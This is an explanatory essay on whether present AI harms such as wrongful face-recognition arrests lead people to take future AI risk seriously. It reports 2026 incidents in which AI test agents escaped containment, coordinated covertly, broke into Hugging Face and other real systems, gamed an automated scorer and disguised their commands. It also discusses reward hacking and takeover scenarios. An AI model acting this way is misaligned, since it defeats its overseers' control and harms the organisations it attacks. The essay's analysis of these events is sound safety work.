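# Do present-day AI harms make the public and researchers take future AI risk seriously?

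## The claim and the steps it depends on

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems have already helped put innocent people in jail and broken into companies' computers, and many researchers warn that more capable systems could do much worse. A *present harm* is damage that an AI system has already done to identifiable people or organisations. A *future risk* is damage that more capable AI systems might do later, including a loss of human control and human extinction. *Existential risk* is the part of future risk that would end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. People who work on AI policy have argued for about a decade over how present harms and future risk are related. Some think that present harms are the best way to get anyone to care about future risk, while others think that the two compete for the same attention, money and legislation. Both views depend on guesses about how people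 react to news of a harm, which researchers can test.

### Two present harms

In July 2025 officers arrested Angela Lipps, a 50-year-old grandmother, outside her home in Tennessee for bank thefts in North Dakota, a state she says she had never visited. A police investigator there had run the picture from a thief's fake ID through face-recognition software, which returned Lipps's social media photo as a possible lead. In a federal lawsuit, which ABC News covered in *Grandmother falsely accused of bank theft after alleged AI facial recognition match* (2026), Lipps alleges that a Fargo detective then asked for an arrest warrant without a proper investigation, although her build, features and tattoos differed from those of the woman on the banks' cameras. She spent about six months in jail, some of it while Tennessee dealt with alleged probation violations from an older, unrelated case. She got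 out on Christmas Eve, after bank records had placed her in Tennessee at the time of the thefts, but by then she had lost her home and her car.

A year later an AI agent system, a program that carries out long tasks by itself, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. It reached some internal data and several credentials, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). Five days after that disclosure, OpenAI announced that its own models, which it had been putting through security tests, were responsible, though nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face.

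The Lipps arrest and the intrusion raise different worries about future AI. Face-recognition software finds lookalikes, and in Lipps's case it found one. By her account, the failure was that people did not check the result. Better software might make such arrests rarer. But if officials trust a machine's answer too readily, that problem carries over to more capable systems, which they will have more reason to trust. In the intrusion, the agents were able to get past limits their makers had set because they were good at finding security holes, so with more capable agents the next such episode could be worse.

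OpenAI calls the intrusion a "warning shot" in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). A *warning shot* is a real but limited AI failure that shows on a small scale what a later catastrophe might look like. A *near miss* is an event that could have done great damage but did little. The intrusion was arguably both, since Hugging Face found no sign that the agents tampered with the public models and datasets that its users download.

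None of this settles how people will react. Six months in jail is easier to picture than a stolen credential, so the jail case may well move more readers, even though it is less informative about loss of control.

### Grounding and distraction

The *grounding claim* is that awareness of present harms makes people take future risk more seriously, or makes researchers attend to the effects of their work. In the version about the public, people find it easier to believe in a present harm, such as a named woman in jail, than in a machine that nobody has built yet, and those who accept that the present harm is real will be more willing to listen to warnings about the future machine.

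Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a think tank, gave an early and fairly careful statement of the version about researchers. Because most AI researchers work on existing systems, *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence* (Baum 2018) proposes starting with the effects of those systems: discrimination, military uses, and the safety of medical AI and self-driving cars. Baum argues that researchers who get used to caring about these effects form a social norm, which could help later in two ways. The norm might last until today's distant AI becomes current, when researchers who hold it would turn to that AI as a matter of course. Or the habit of ethical reflection might lead some of them to think about future generations now.

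Baum offers no data on AI researchers for either route. For the first, there is an analogy with norms against slavery, racism and sexism, which have proved durable. This gives some reason to expect a norm to last, but less reason to expect a norm about biased software to extend to a different kind of danger. The first route also needs time, because the norm has to be in place before the dangerous systems are.

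The *distraction claim*, which people make in both directions, is that attention to either present AI harms or future AI risk reduces attention to the other. In 2016 Kate Crawford, then a principal researcher at Microsoft, wrote in the *New York Times* that hand-wringing over superintelligent machines was "a distraction from the very real problems with artificial intelligence today". Conversely, *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024), a survey of the dispute, reports that people who fear uncontrollable AI worry that dealing only with algorithmic harms is like rearranging the deck chairs on the Titanic. Strictly speaking, that is a charge of futility, and it becomes a distraction claim only if the people dealing with those harms would otherwise have paid attention to uncontrollable AI.

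Either direction requires a scarce resource. One candidate is worry. The *finite pool of worry* is the hypothesis that people can worry only so much in total, so more worry about one thing means less about another. Baum points to a similar pattern in climate politics, where near-term issues such as economic growth commonly draw attention away from global warming. Other candidates are money, newspaper space and legislators' time, which need not all be limited in the same way. A country's worry about AI can grow, but the number of days in a parliamentary session is fixed. Bristow and colleagues list how far resources are zero-sum as one of the points on which the two sides disagree.

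The grounding claim and the distraction claim can both be true of the same event. A scandal over face recognition could make every voter slightly more afraid of future AI and also lead legislators to devote the year's only AI bill to rules about police line-ups.

### Where the dispute came from

Baum traces the quarrel's revival in the 2010s to two developments. Deep learning, the technique behind most recent progress in AI, brought AI into medicine and cars. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), together with warnings from celebrities, brought the idea of an AI takeover to a wide audience. Baum (2016) described the two resulting camps in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, and the 2018 paper named them. *Futurists* want attention to go to radically transformative AI that may come later, while *presentists* want it to go to AI that exists or soon will. Presentists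 often cited the AI researcher Andrew Ng, who compared worrying about advanced AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars.

Baum thought a second division mattered more, between *intellectualists*, who build AI for its own sake, and *societalists*, who build it for its effects on society. Each group contains both futurists and presentists. Many researchers regard social effects as someone else's responsibility. Baum connects this to what science rewards, since the US National Science Foundation judges grant proposals on intellectual merit and broader impacts, and scientists often treat the second as less important. If that is right, a researcher who ignores future risk may have no view about it, because he ignores social effects of every kind, including wrongful arrests. He would have to accept that social effects are his responsibility before a present harm could make him take future risk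 seriously.

A year later, Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019) called the division a mistake. In *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, they argue that people focused on the long term should care about present issues because the research directions, policies and collaborations that form around them could do much to shape what happens later. People focused on the present could use the long-term group's forecasting and contingency planning. Baum similarly notes that legal scholars learn how the technology works through rules for present AI, and that these rules bring people with AI training into government. These benefits do not depend on anyone's fears, so work on present harms could be useful preparation even if the grounding claim is false.

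In *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020) argue that "near-term" and "long-term" each combine four separate dimensions: how capable the AI system is, when its impact comes, how certain the harm is and how large it is. All four are matters of degree. The table below applies these dimensions to the two opening cases and to the outcome that futurists fear most.

| | Lipps's arrest | The Hugging Face intrusion | Extinction through loss of control |
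|---|---|---|---|
| Capability of the system | Face matching in everyday police use | Unreleased research model at the frontier | Well beyond today's systems |
| Time of impact | Immediate | Immediate | Later, and permanent |
| Certainty | It happened; a court has yet to assign blame | It happened; both companies describe it | Experts disagree |
| Size | One person | A few companies | Everyone |

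Confusing these dimensions can produce rebuttals that don't address the original claim. The AI researcher Oren Etzioni once argued against Bostrom's warnings about the size of the risk by citing a survey about timing, in which experts did not expect superhuman AI soon. But as Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied, Bostrom's argument did not depend on superhuman AI coming soon.

Prunkl and Whittlestone suspect that much of the division arises because the best-understood harms are mostly limited, while those that could be enormous are mostly speculative. The grounding claim depends on people's certainty about the first kind making them more confident about the second. In Prunkl and Whittlestone's scheme, slow and lasting damage from today's systems falls between present harm and future risk. Their examples are inequality that biased algorithms make hard to reverse and a gradual change in what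 people expect to keep private.

By 2024, after public warnings in 2023 had revived the dispute, Bristow and colleagues also found the old near-term and long-term labels misleading about timing. They argued that bias and discrimination will continue for the foreseeable future, so they are hardly "near-term", and that failures of control might do serious damage within a decade, "if not already".

### From a harm to a changed decision

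For the grounding claim to hold all the way from an event to somebody's conduct, a series of things has to happen:

1. A harm occurs.
2. People hear of it.
3. They judge AI to be more dangerous than they did before.
4. That judgement spreads from the harm they heard about to a different, later risk. This spread is *transfer*.
5. The issue rises in *salience*, which is how high people rank it among all the issues they care about.
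6. Researchers and companies change what they do.

Some people drop out along the way. If, for illustration, half were lost at each step from the second to the fifth, then out of 1,000 people, 500 would hear of the harm, 250 would judge AI more dangerous, 125 would extend that judgement to future systems, and about 60 would move AI up their list of priorities.

The history of false face matches shows how this happens. Lauren Yu and Nathan Freed Wessler of the American Civil Liberties Union, a civil rights group, count fourteen publicly known wrongful arrests in the United States that followed such matches (*More than a dozen wrongful arrests due to police reliance*). The fourteenth person added to the list, Kimberlee Williams, was in jail in 2021, about five years before the group publicised her case, and the police had not told the court that their suspicion came from face recognition. The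 true number is certainly higher, because the list does not include Alain Vizcay Osorio, whom police in Kentucky arrested in 2024.

When a harm does make the news, the coverage assigns blame. ABC News's headline was about a falsely accused grandmother, and a reader could finish the story angry at the Fargo police but no warier of AI. The German broadcaster DW's report on the July intrusion, Fatimah's *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (2026), blamed the AI model. People can also hear of a harm and dismiss it. When the ACLU sued the Detroit police in 2021 over the arrest of Robert Williams, supporters of face recognition called the arrest an unfortunate but isolated mistake.

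Present AI harms can lead to action even when concern about them does not transfer to future AI risk. The settlement of that lawsuit bars Detroit police from seeking a warrant based only on a face-recognition lead and a photo line-up. Indiana has put a similar rule into law, and more than 20 cities and other jurisdictions have banned police use of the technology. In November 2026 a federal judge let Osorio's lawsuit proceed, ruling that the constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", as ID Tech reported in *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). These are gains for people in Lipps's position, but they do not limit companies that train autonomous agents, and they did not require anyone to worry about future AI.

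OpenAI's response to the intrusion is closer to what the grounding claim predicts for developers. The company says it is isolating its test environments better, restricting internet access and using more computing power to monitor its models' reasoning. But OpenAI also gives the abilities of its next model, Astra, as a separate reason for these changes, so the intrusion does not fully explain them.

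The fifth step is easy to confuse with *concern*, which is how worried people say they are about a risk when asked. Suppose a voter scores her worries out of ten: rent 9, health care 8, crime 7, AI 3. After she reads about Lipps, her score for AI rises to 6. A pollster who asks only about AI will find that her concern has doubled, but one who asks her to rank her problems will find no change, since AI is still fourth. The next year, crime falls in her town and her score for it drops to 5. AI is now third, so its salience has risen, though her concern about it hasn't changed. At the next election, one candidate promises a strict AI law and the other promises cheaper rents, and she votes for the one promising cheaper rents.

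An engineer at an AI company can likewise be more worried than last year and still work to the launch date her manager set. Action can also come before concern or salience, since one plaintiff with a good lawyer can change police practice in a city where hardly anyone thinks about AI.

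## When a present harm is evidence about a future risk

Reading about Angela Lipps's six months in jail may make someone more afraid of all kinds of AI, whether or not the story gives them good reason to be. A present harm can make people worry about an unrelated future risk, or fail to make them worry about a closely related one. The grounding claim is about what people come to believe, so it could be true even if they were wrong to believe it. But people who campaign on present harms usually think the harms are also good evidence about future risks, and some harms are much better evidence than others.

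### How far a harm should move a belief

Bayes' rule is the standard formula for revising a probability when new evidence comes in. Take as the future risk the statement that developers will one day lose control of a very capable AI system and never regain it. Then take a present harm. How likely was this harm if the statement is true, and how likely was it if the statement is false? Dividing the first number by the second gives the *likelihood ratio*. The rule uses odds, which are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false:

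new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose the reader starts with a probability of 0.20 that the risk is real. Her odds are 0.20 / 0.80, or 0.25. If the harm is three times as likely when the risk is real as when it is not, her odds should rise to 0.75, which is a probability of about 0.43. If the harm is only 1.05 times as likely, her odds should rise to just 0.2625, which is a probability of about 0.21.

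The ratio does not depend on how severe the harm was. A theft of passwords that hurt nobody can have a ratio of 3, even though an innocent woman's imprisonment can have a ratio close to 1. Because a future catastrophe cannot cause a present harm, the ratio can exceed 1 only if something that exists today makes both more likely, or if the harm helps to bring the catastrophe about.

Repeated harms are easy to overcount. The American Civil Liberties Union's list of wrongful arrests after false face matches had fourteen names, but the arrests are not independent pieces of evidence. Once the reader knows that the software picks out lookalikes and that some police forces don't check its results, she should expect more such arrests whether or not future AI is dangerous. So it would be a mistake to multiply fourteen likelihood ratios of 1.05, which gives almost 2 and would raise her probability from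 0.20 to 0.33.

### What could connect them

A present harm and a future catastrophe might share a technical cause that does more damage as systems become more capable. They might come from the same institutional failure, such as haste, weak testing or poor oversight. Many present harms might accumulate into a large one. Or a present harm and a future catastrophe might have only the word "AI" in common. For example, if food spoils because a shop's "AI-powered" freezer alarm has a flat battery, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the reader's estimate should stay at 0.20, even if the failure annoys her.

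Biased or mistaken face recognition has a weak technical link to loss of control, because better software would make fewer false matches. The institutional link is somewhat stronger, since officials may also trust more capable systems too readily. But people trusted machines too much long before AI, and would keep doing so even if advanced AI turned out to be perfectly safe. A likelihood ratio not far above 1.05 seems about right for anyone worried about a machine takeover.

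Chatbots that flatter distressed users are a harder case. A common explanation is that developers train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their answers, and people like to hear that they are right. If so, the flattery resembles *reward hacking*, in which a model finds a way to earn its training reward without doing what its developers wanted. This problem may not shrink as models become more capable, since a more capable model can find more ways to earn the reward.

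Some of the evidence is encouraging. Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* reports that the evaluation lab Transluce tested several generations of chatbots on 690,853 simulated users in distress. OpenAI's older GPT-4o encouraged delusions in 82% of chats, while its newer GPT-5.6 Sol did so in about 6%. Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini improved by similar amounts, but Grok 4.5 still encouraged delusions in 36% of chats. Because the users were simulated, the percentages may not exactly match those in real conversations, but a fall this large shows that developers can suppress the behaviour when they try.

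When companies fix a present harm, the improvement can lower a reader's estimate of a future risk. If she gives it a likelihood ratio of 0.8, her estimate falls from 0.20 to about 0.17. But she might doubt that future risks would be fixed the same way, because Platformer credits the improvement to lawsuits over users' suicides, and no lawsuit could correct companies after a catastrophe that left nobody alive to sue.

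### Harms that add up

So far the present harm has been a symptom of some condition that might also produce a catastrophe. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, the philosopher Kasirzadeh (2024) describes a more direct connection, in which present harms could help cause the catastrophe. Most writing on existential risk from AI assumes what Kasirzadeh calls the *decisive* kind, a single abrupt catastrophe, typically caused by a superintelligent system. The philosopher Toby Ord makes this part of his definition, so a run of smaller disasters would not count. In what Kasirzadeh calls the *accumulative* kind, smaller disruptions build up and weaken society until some trigger causes a collapse from which it cannot recover.

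Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a story set in 2040. Fakes have become so common that people no longer believe what they see. Governments watch everyone, household devices are easy to hack, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts the power on three continents. Already unstable markets crash, false stories about the blackout set off riots, and governments busy with their own crises cannot act together. Regional conflicts grow into wars. None of these systems is superintelligent, and none could have caused the catastrophe alone.

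On this view a wrongful arrest can be a small part of the danger itself. Kasirzadeh includes discrimination, surveillance and the loss of trust in institutions among the risks that build up, but accepts that not every social harm matters on an existential scale. It is hard to know whether the total is rising, because societies also repair damage. After Robert Williams's arrest, for example, a court settlement changed how the Detroit police use face matches. Kasirzadeh's diagram of the accumulative path shows such recoveries as dips in a line that climbs overall. Evidence that the line does climb would have to include repairs as well as harms.

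Kasirzadeh answers two objections. The first is that earlier civilisations collapsed without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh replies that today's world is far more connected, as COVID-19 showed when a local outbreak disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that shocks spread quickly, but weaker evidence that recovery would be impossible, since vaccines and aid spread through the same connections. The second objection is that nobody can track or predict so many interacting harms. Kasirzadeh replies that this is a reason to build monitoring, much as financial regulators watch for risks to the whole banking system. That may well be sensible policy, but the critical thresholds are still unknown, so nobody can say how much one more wrongful arrest raises the risk of collapse.

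Different present harms are therefore informative about each kind of risk. How widespread and lasting today's damage is matters to someone who fears slow accumulation, while someone who fears a decisive takeover has more reason to look for signs that capable systems escape their developers' control. One such sign appeared in July 2026.

### The intrusions of July 2026

On 21 July OpenAI (2026) disclosed that two models it was testing had left their isolated test environment, reached the internet and broken into Hugging Face. One was the recently released GPT-5.6 Sol. The other, a more capable research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, did most of the damage. The test measured how well the models could exploit software flaws, and OpenAI had loosened the safeguards that normally make its models refuse such work.

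According to the technical report that OpenAI published later, the trouble had started in May, when agents in training runs began leaving messages for one another on an internal service meant to supply them with software. By 26 May some had reached the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm about a test run. Staff traced the activity to the agents and advised that the run could continue. On 4 July the agents' activity caused a complete outage of the service. OpenAI took it offline, fixed the weaknesses it had found and resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July, but by the next day agents had found another way out.

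The agents compromised parts of Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July without knowing who was behind it, and OpenAI did not connect it with its own models until 20 July, a week after the intrusion ended. The agents had taken four private code repositories, in addition to the credentials and internal data that Hugging Face had reported, and had used four accounts on other online services. Hugging Face reconstructed the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events and reported it to law enforcement. Nobody was hurt. Inside OpenAI, agents gained administrator access to a research computing cluster between 13 and 19 July.

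OpenAI let outside researchers from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, examine what the agents had done. *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026), written by one of these researchers, describes the findings. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately had found a way to communicate, and 700 of them worked together on the attack. In less than a week, they exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on one message board alone. Some accepted the risk of failing their own task so that the group could learn something.

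The investigators also corrected OpenAI's explanation of the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had said that the models were trying to get the test's solutions. Cotra writes that the agents already had a trick for working out the answer to any task in the test, but they believed that an automated scorer would check whether they had found the answer honestly. Most of those that attacked Hugging Face were looking for ways to fool the scorer. In about 7% of the transcripts the investigators studied, an agent pretended to run one command while running another. According to Platformer, the scorer never checked the transcripts. The investigators found between three and six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human to misconduct, and none in which it did so.

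Anthropic responded to OpenAI's disclosure by searching 141,006 of its own test runs. On 30 July 2026, it reported six runs in which its Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*). The earliest run was in April. The two organisations that Anthropic had reached had not noticed the break-ins.

These runs differed from OpenAI's in an important way. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but because of a misunderstanding with an outside testing company, the connection was open. The models did not have to break out, and for much of the time they treated real computers as part of the exercise. What they did once there were signs to the contrary varied:

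- Claude Opus 4.7 recognised in four runs that its target was real and carried on anyway. It reached a database with several hundred rows of a company's data.
- Claude Mythos 5 put a malicious software package on a public site, where 15 real systems ran it within about an hour. Early on, its written reasoning noted that this would be "NOT okay" on the real internet, but it then concluded that it was in a simulation.
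- An unreleased research model concluded that its target was real and stopped.

Anthropic considers this closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values, and it draws "cautious optimism" from the newest model's behaviour. It also warns that three uncontrolled incidents cannot establish a trend. The open connection does not explain every incident. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes another, which the UK AI Security Institute had reported on 4 August, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions online during a test that deliberately included internet access.

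### Does the intrusion support fears of lost control?

Experts disagreed in public about the word "rogue". Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity researcher at the University of Surrey, rejected it in Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack*, saying the system had cheated to do what its testers asked. Konstantinos Gkoutzis of Imperial College London made a similar argument in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to OpenAI / Hugging Face incident*. He said that researchers have documented such gaming of tests for years, and that the real story was a company's failure to contain its own experiment. In *Did OpenAI's New Model Go Rogue?*, the computer scientist and writer Newport likewise attributed the incident to the unpredictability of language models.

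Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI testing company Apollo Research, thought the word "rogue" fitted if it means behaviour far outside what the developers intended. He agreed that it does not fit if it means a model with malicious goals of its own. But the classic argument for loss of control does not depend on malice. It holds that systems with quite different goals will share certain useful sub-goals, such as getting more resources or avoiding being switched off, and may do harm in pursuing them. So "It was only trying to pass the test" fairly describes both the July intrusion and what people like Hobbhahn fear. In Fortune's *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026), he called the intrusion clear evidence that society does not yet know how to build such agents safely.

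A better argument against reading too much into the case is that OpenAI had loosened the safeguards. When the company later repeated the test with the instructions and software used in public ChatGPT, the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold. This is more reassuring about released products than about the models companies keep for internal use, which are often the most capable. An OpenAI employee told Booth (2026), in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, that the company did not monitor its model evaluation system by default.

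Some people doubted OpenAI's motives. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, pointed out in ABC News' *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control* (2026) that investors read stories about dangerous models as stories about powerful ones. In terms of Bayes' rule, if OpenAI would call its models alarming whatever happened, its doing so has a likelihood ratio of about 1. That is a good reason to discount how the company described the break-in, but not much reason to doubt that it happened, since Hugging Face had reported it to the police before OpenAI came forward. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* adds that OpenAI took days to notice, which a company seeking good publicity would have little reason to advertise. Timnit Gebru, a prominent critic of AI companies, said by contrast in Combs (2026), *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?*,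 that OpenAI's talk of a "partnership" with Hugging Face made the matter sound less serious than it was.

Part of the disagreement is about what each expert already knew. Someone who has followed reward hacking for years learns little from one more example, so the ratio may be low for Gkoutzis. Cotra had also followed it but was still wrong about five things, including the number of agents, their communication and their attempts to disguise what they did. Six months earlier, the publicly known cases were mostly single agents tampering with a test. Cotra wrote that, compared with those cases, the July attack felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover".

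Cotra reasons that another jump of the same size could lead agents to set up a hidden, lasting presence inside an AI company, and that they might be capable of this within six months. They could then interfere with the company's monitoring and with the models it builds next, while the company and eventually governments handed them more and more work. What the agents did to OpenAI's own cluster supports the early part of this sequence. The later part depends on nobody noticing for a long time, and the July agents, which were trying to fool an automated scorer, gave no sign of planning for that. The percentage is also a feeling about how far along we are in a sequence that has never happened before, so it should not be read as a forecast. A ratio of 3 for the July case seems defensible, but nobody has a way to measure it.

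The institutional link is easier to defend because people who disagree about rogue AI largely agree about this link. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, used to audit systems for nuclear plants, which often physically disconnect critical computers from the internet. Khlaaf told Booth that OpenAI's test environment was never truly sealed. Stephen Casper of Harvard was surprised that the company had only just begun to monitor whole sequences of an agent's actions. Some experts thought the models might have reached a level of risk at which OpenAI's own policy required a pause in development, according to Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has already blown past its own internal red lines* (2026). Justin Cappos of New York University blamed competition, which he argued leaves a company little reason to adopt costly controls on its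 own, according to the university's *What Went Wrong*.

Another reason to take the few known cases seriously is that a year without reported incidents is weak evidence that nothing has gone wrong. Laws in California and New York require AI companies to report a safety incident only if it risks more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars in damage. Booth points out that OpenAI had no legal duty to disclose the intrusion. Anthropic's earliest break-in went unnoticed for about three months, until the company looked for it.

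### If future failures differ in kind

All of this assumes that future failures will resemble present ones. If they differ in kind, fixing today's faults may give developers a false sense of security.

The machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt set out this worry carefully in 2022, when chatbots were far weaker than they are now. The title of his series, *More Is Different for AI*, borrows from a 1972 essay by the physicist Philip Anderson, who argued that more of the same thing can produce something new. A little uranium does nothing special, but enough of it, packed densely, starts a nuclear reaction. Steinhardt argued that machine-learning systems had repeatedly gained new abilities just by growing, so people should expect further surprises that extrapolating from past failures would miss.

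Most predictions about AI failures start either from existing systems or from a comparison with humans. In *Thought experiments provide a third anchor*, Steinhardt (2022) proposed adding imagined cases, which can show what a much more capable system might do even if no current one does it. He recommended averaging over several starting points because each has its own blind spots. In *Anchor Weights for ML*, he gave rough weights of 4 to current machine learning, 3 to complex systems in general, 2 to thought experiments and 0.3 to humans. Current machine learning has a bit over a third of the total weight, and thought experiments have about a fifth. The weights are one person's judgement, but even a writer known for arguing that the future will be different gave the most weight to current systems.

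The July intrusion is a fair test of this advice. Anyone extrapolating from known reward hacks would have correctly expected more cheating on tests. Thought experiments had suggested other parts of the intrusion. *ML systems will have weird failure modes* (Steinhardt, 2022), for example, considers a system that behaves well in training because it has worked out that its trainers are watching. The July agents were cruder, but they acted on a belief about what their scorer would check. Using both methods would have given a better forecast than using either alone, though it might still have missed the 700 agents working together.

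False reassurance is also a danger, as two examples from the same summer show. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses it had found on 5 July, but the fix held only for about as long as testing was paused. GPT-5.6 Sol, which encouraged delusions in only 6% of Transluce's chats, was one of the two models that attacked Hugging Face. Training had largely removed one way of meeting the grader's criteria by harming others, but had left other ways in place.

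The AI researcher Rohin Shah said in 2019 that AI systems will probably fail in lesser ways before they fail in ways that could cause extinction, and that developers will presumably learn from this and "not just hack around it and fix it and redeploy it" (quoted in Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, *AI Risk Skepticism*, 2023). His example was the large body of research on fairness that followed the discovery of biased systems. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy object that nobody knows how quickly AI will advance or how a future system will fail, and they compare waiting for trouble to buying a fire extinguisher when the house is already burning.

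The intrusion bears out the first half of Shah's prediction, since a limited failure did come before any catastrophe. The second half held up poorly in early July, when OpenAI patched the service and restarted the tests within days. It held up better after 20 July. Another company had been hacked by then, and this time OpenAI stopped the test for good and locked away the prototype.

The objection also weakens the evidence from today's failures. If future systems are too different for today's repairs to be evidence about them, then today's failures are weak evidence too, and the likelihood ratio moves towards 1 for both. A person who dismisses the improvement in chatbots on these grounds cannot also treat the July intrusion as strong proof of a coming takeover. Institutional failures are less affected by this problem, because a company whose staff let a test continue after an alarm could respond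 the same way to a kind of failure nobody has imagined yet.

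## How a concrete case changes a person's sense of risk

Hardly anyone who reads about Angela Lipps's arrest calculates a likelihood ratio. Psychologists have spent fifty years studying how people judge risk without such calculations, and have proposed several ways one vivid case could change someone's sense of danger. Many of the famous experiments had between a few dozen and a couple of hundred participants. Since about 2011, other researchers have repeated a number of them, often with much larger samples, and did not reproduce some of the best-known results. Almost none of the experiments involved AI, so applying their findings to it requires some guesswork.

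### Examples that come easily to mind

The *availability heuristic* is a mental shortcut in which people judge how common or likely something is by how easily they can think of examples. Tversky and Kahneman (1973) introduced the idea in *Availability* and tested it in ten studies. In one, 99 people each heard a list of 39 names, with 19 very famous people of one sex and 20 less famous people of the other, and then judged whether it contained more men or more women. Eighty wrongly chose the sex with the famous names. Other participants, who tried to write the names down, remembered an average of 12.3 of the 19 famous names and only 8.4 of the 20 others. This is consistent with people judging which group was larger by how easily they could recall its names.

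In another study, 152 people judged whether each of five consonants appears more often as the first or the third letter of English words. All five are more common as the third letter, but it is easier to think of words that start with K than of words with K as the third letter, and 105 people chose first place for most of the letters. FORRT's *Availability*, an entry in a public record of repeated experiments, lists a successful replication from 2016 with about 2,900 people and a moderate effect (half a standard deviation).

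The mistake is better established than its explanation. Tversky and Kahneman chose their five letters from the eight consonants that are more common in third place than in first. Someone who assumes that consonants are more common in first place would be right about most consonants but wrong about these five, without trying to recall any words.

To separate how easily examples come to mind from how many come to mind, Norbert Schwarz and colleagues (1991) asked people for either six or twelve examples of their own assertive behaviour. Those asked for twelve rated themselves as less assertive, apparently because finding twelve was hard. Similarly, someone who has to list twelve AI disasters might be calmer than someone who has to list two. But Replication Index's *Why Are Ease of Retrieval Effects so Hard to Replicate?* (2021) describes rumours that researchers had failed to replicate such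 effects and had not published the failures, so this prediction deserves little confidence.

*Judged Frequency of Lethal Events* (Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues, 1978) applied availability to causes of death. The researchers told 74 people how many Americans die each year from either car accidents or electrocution, and asked them to estimate the figure for 40 other causes. People thought floods killed more Americans than asthma, although asthma killed nine times as many. They gave similar estimates for homicide and stroke, although stroke killed about eleven times as many. The researchers also checked 184 days of a local newspaper and found that homicide got 15 times as much space as suicide, despite being less common. Warning people about the influence of publicity and memorable events didn't help. An average of 53.8% of people improved on an earlier group's answers with the warning,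 compared with 52.4% without it.

In *The perception of dramatic risks*, Pachur (2024) reanalysed data from a 1978 American study together with two later data sets, from Germany and Switzerland. Across the three data sets, people's estimates of risk followed the deaths they knew of in their own social circles. Pachur found evidence against a link with media coverage, although textbooks had concluded that the news distorts these estimates. The media in all three countries gave dramatic causes of death far more attention than the death tolls justified, but only the Americans overestimated dramatic causes relative to quiet ones.

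The German and Swiss samples were small, at 45 and 85 people, and how often people think something happens differs from how much it worries them. Still, the findings count against a simple version of the grounding claim. Few readers know anyone who was arrested over a false face match. If they discount what they have only read about, Lipps's story may not even change how common they think such arrests are, let alone what they think about future AI. Knowing someone who lost a job to a chatbot, such as a cousin, might affect them more.

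### Fear and mood

A person can know that flying is safe and still be terrified on the plane. In *Risk as Feelings*, Loewenstein, Weber and colleagues (2001) argued that people respond to a risk partly through the fear or dread they feel at that moment, which often differs from their own assessment of the danger. The fear depends strongly on how vividly they can imagine an outcome and how soon it might come, but hardly at all on how probable it is. When their fear and their assessment conflict, people often act on the fear.

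The article by Loewenstein and colleagues is mostly a review, but it includes a small new study. They asked 115 students to imagine discovering that their taxi driver was drunk, when the only alternative was a five-mile walk. On a scale from 0 to 5, the students rated their own worry at 3.71 and the average student's at 3.16, and they thought themselves more likely than the average student to get out. Loewenstein and colleagues take this as a sign that people's own feelings drive their caution. The evidence is weak, since people may just like to think they are more sensible than average.

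At least one well-known finding behind the claim about probability has failed to replicate. Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee (2001) found that most students preferred $50 to a kiss from their favourite film star when either was certain, but preferred the kiss when the chance of either was 1%. The emotional prize seemed to lose less of its appeal as the odds fell. According to FORRT's *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, a 2018 replication found a very small difference in the opposite direction. *Ethical dilemmas are really important to potential adopters of autonomous vehicles* relies partly on Rottenstreich and Hsee's research to explain how people see the risks of self-driving cars, so the same doubt applies to that explanation.

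There is better evidence for another finding about feelings, that people who think a technology is risky also tend to think it is less useful, as if they judged both from one overall feeling. *Risky therefore not beneficial* (2021) reports two studies that confirmed this for three technologies, although stressing that a technology had few benefits did not make people think it riskier. A story about an AI harm might therefore lower someone's opinion of AI in general, including its benefits, without making her particularly afraid that people will lose control of it.

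Eric Johnson and Amos Tversky (1983) came closest to testing transfer directly. They had people read a newspaper story about a tragic death and then estimate how common various risks were. The story raised estimates for many risks. To the researchers' surprise, estimates rose no more for risks that resembled the one in the story than for the others, and a sad story that didn't mention risk had much the same effect.

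In these experiments, concern about one harm spread to every other risk, however different. A reader saddened by Lipps's story might therefore give higher probabilities for extinction through AI, but also for floods and divorce. A pollster who asked her only about AI would mistake this for a transfer of concern from Lipps's case to AI risk. The effect would also be a poor basis for a campaign, because moods pass and any sufficiently sad story would have the same effect.

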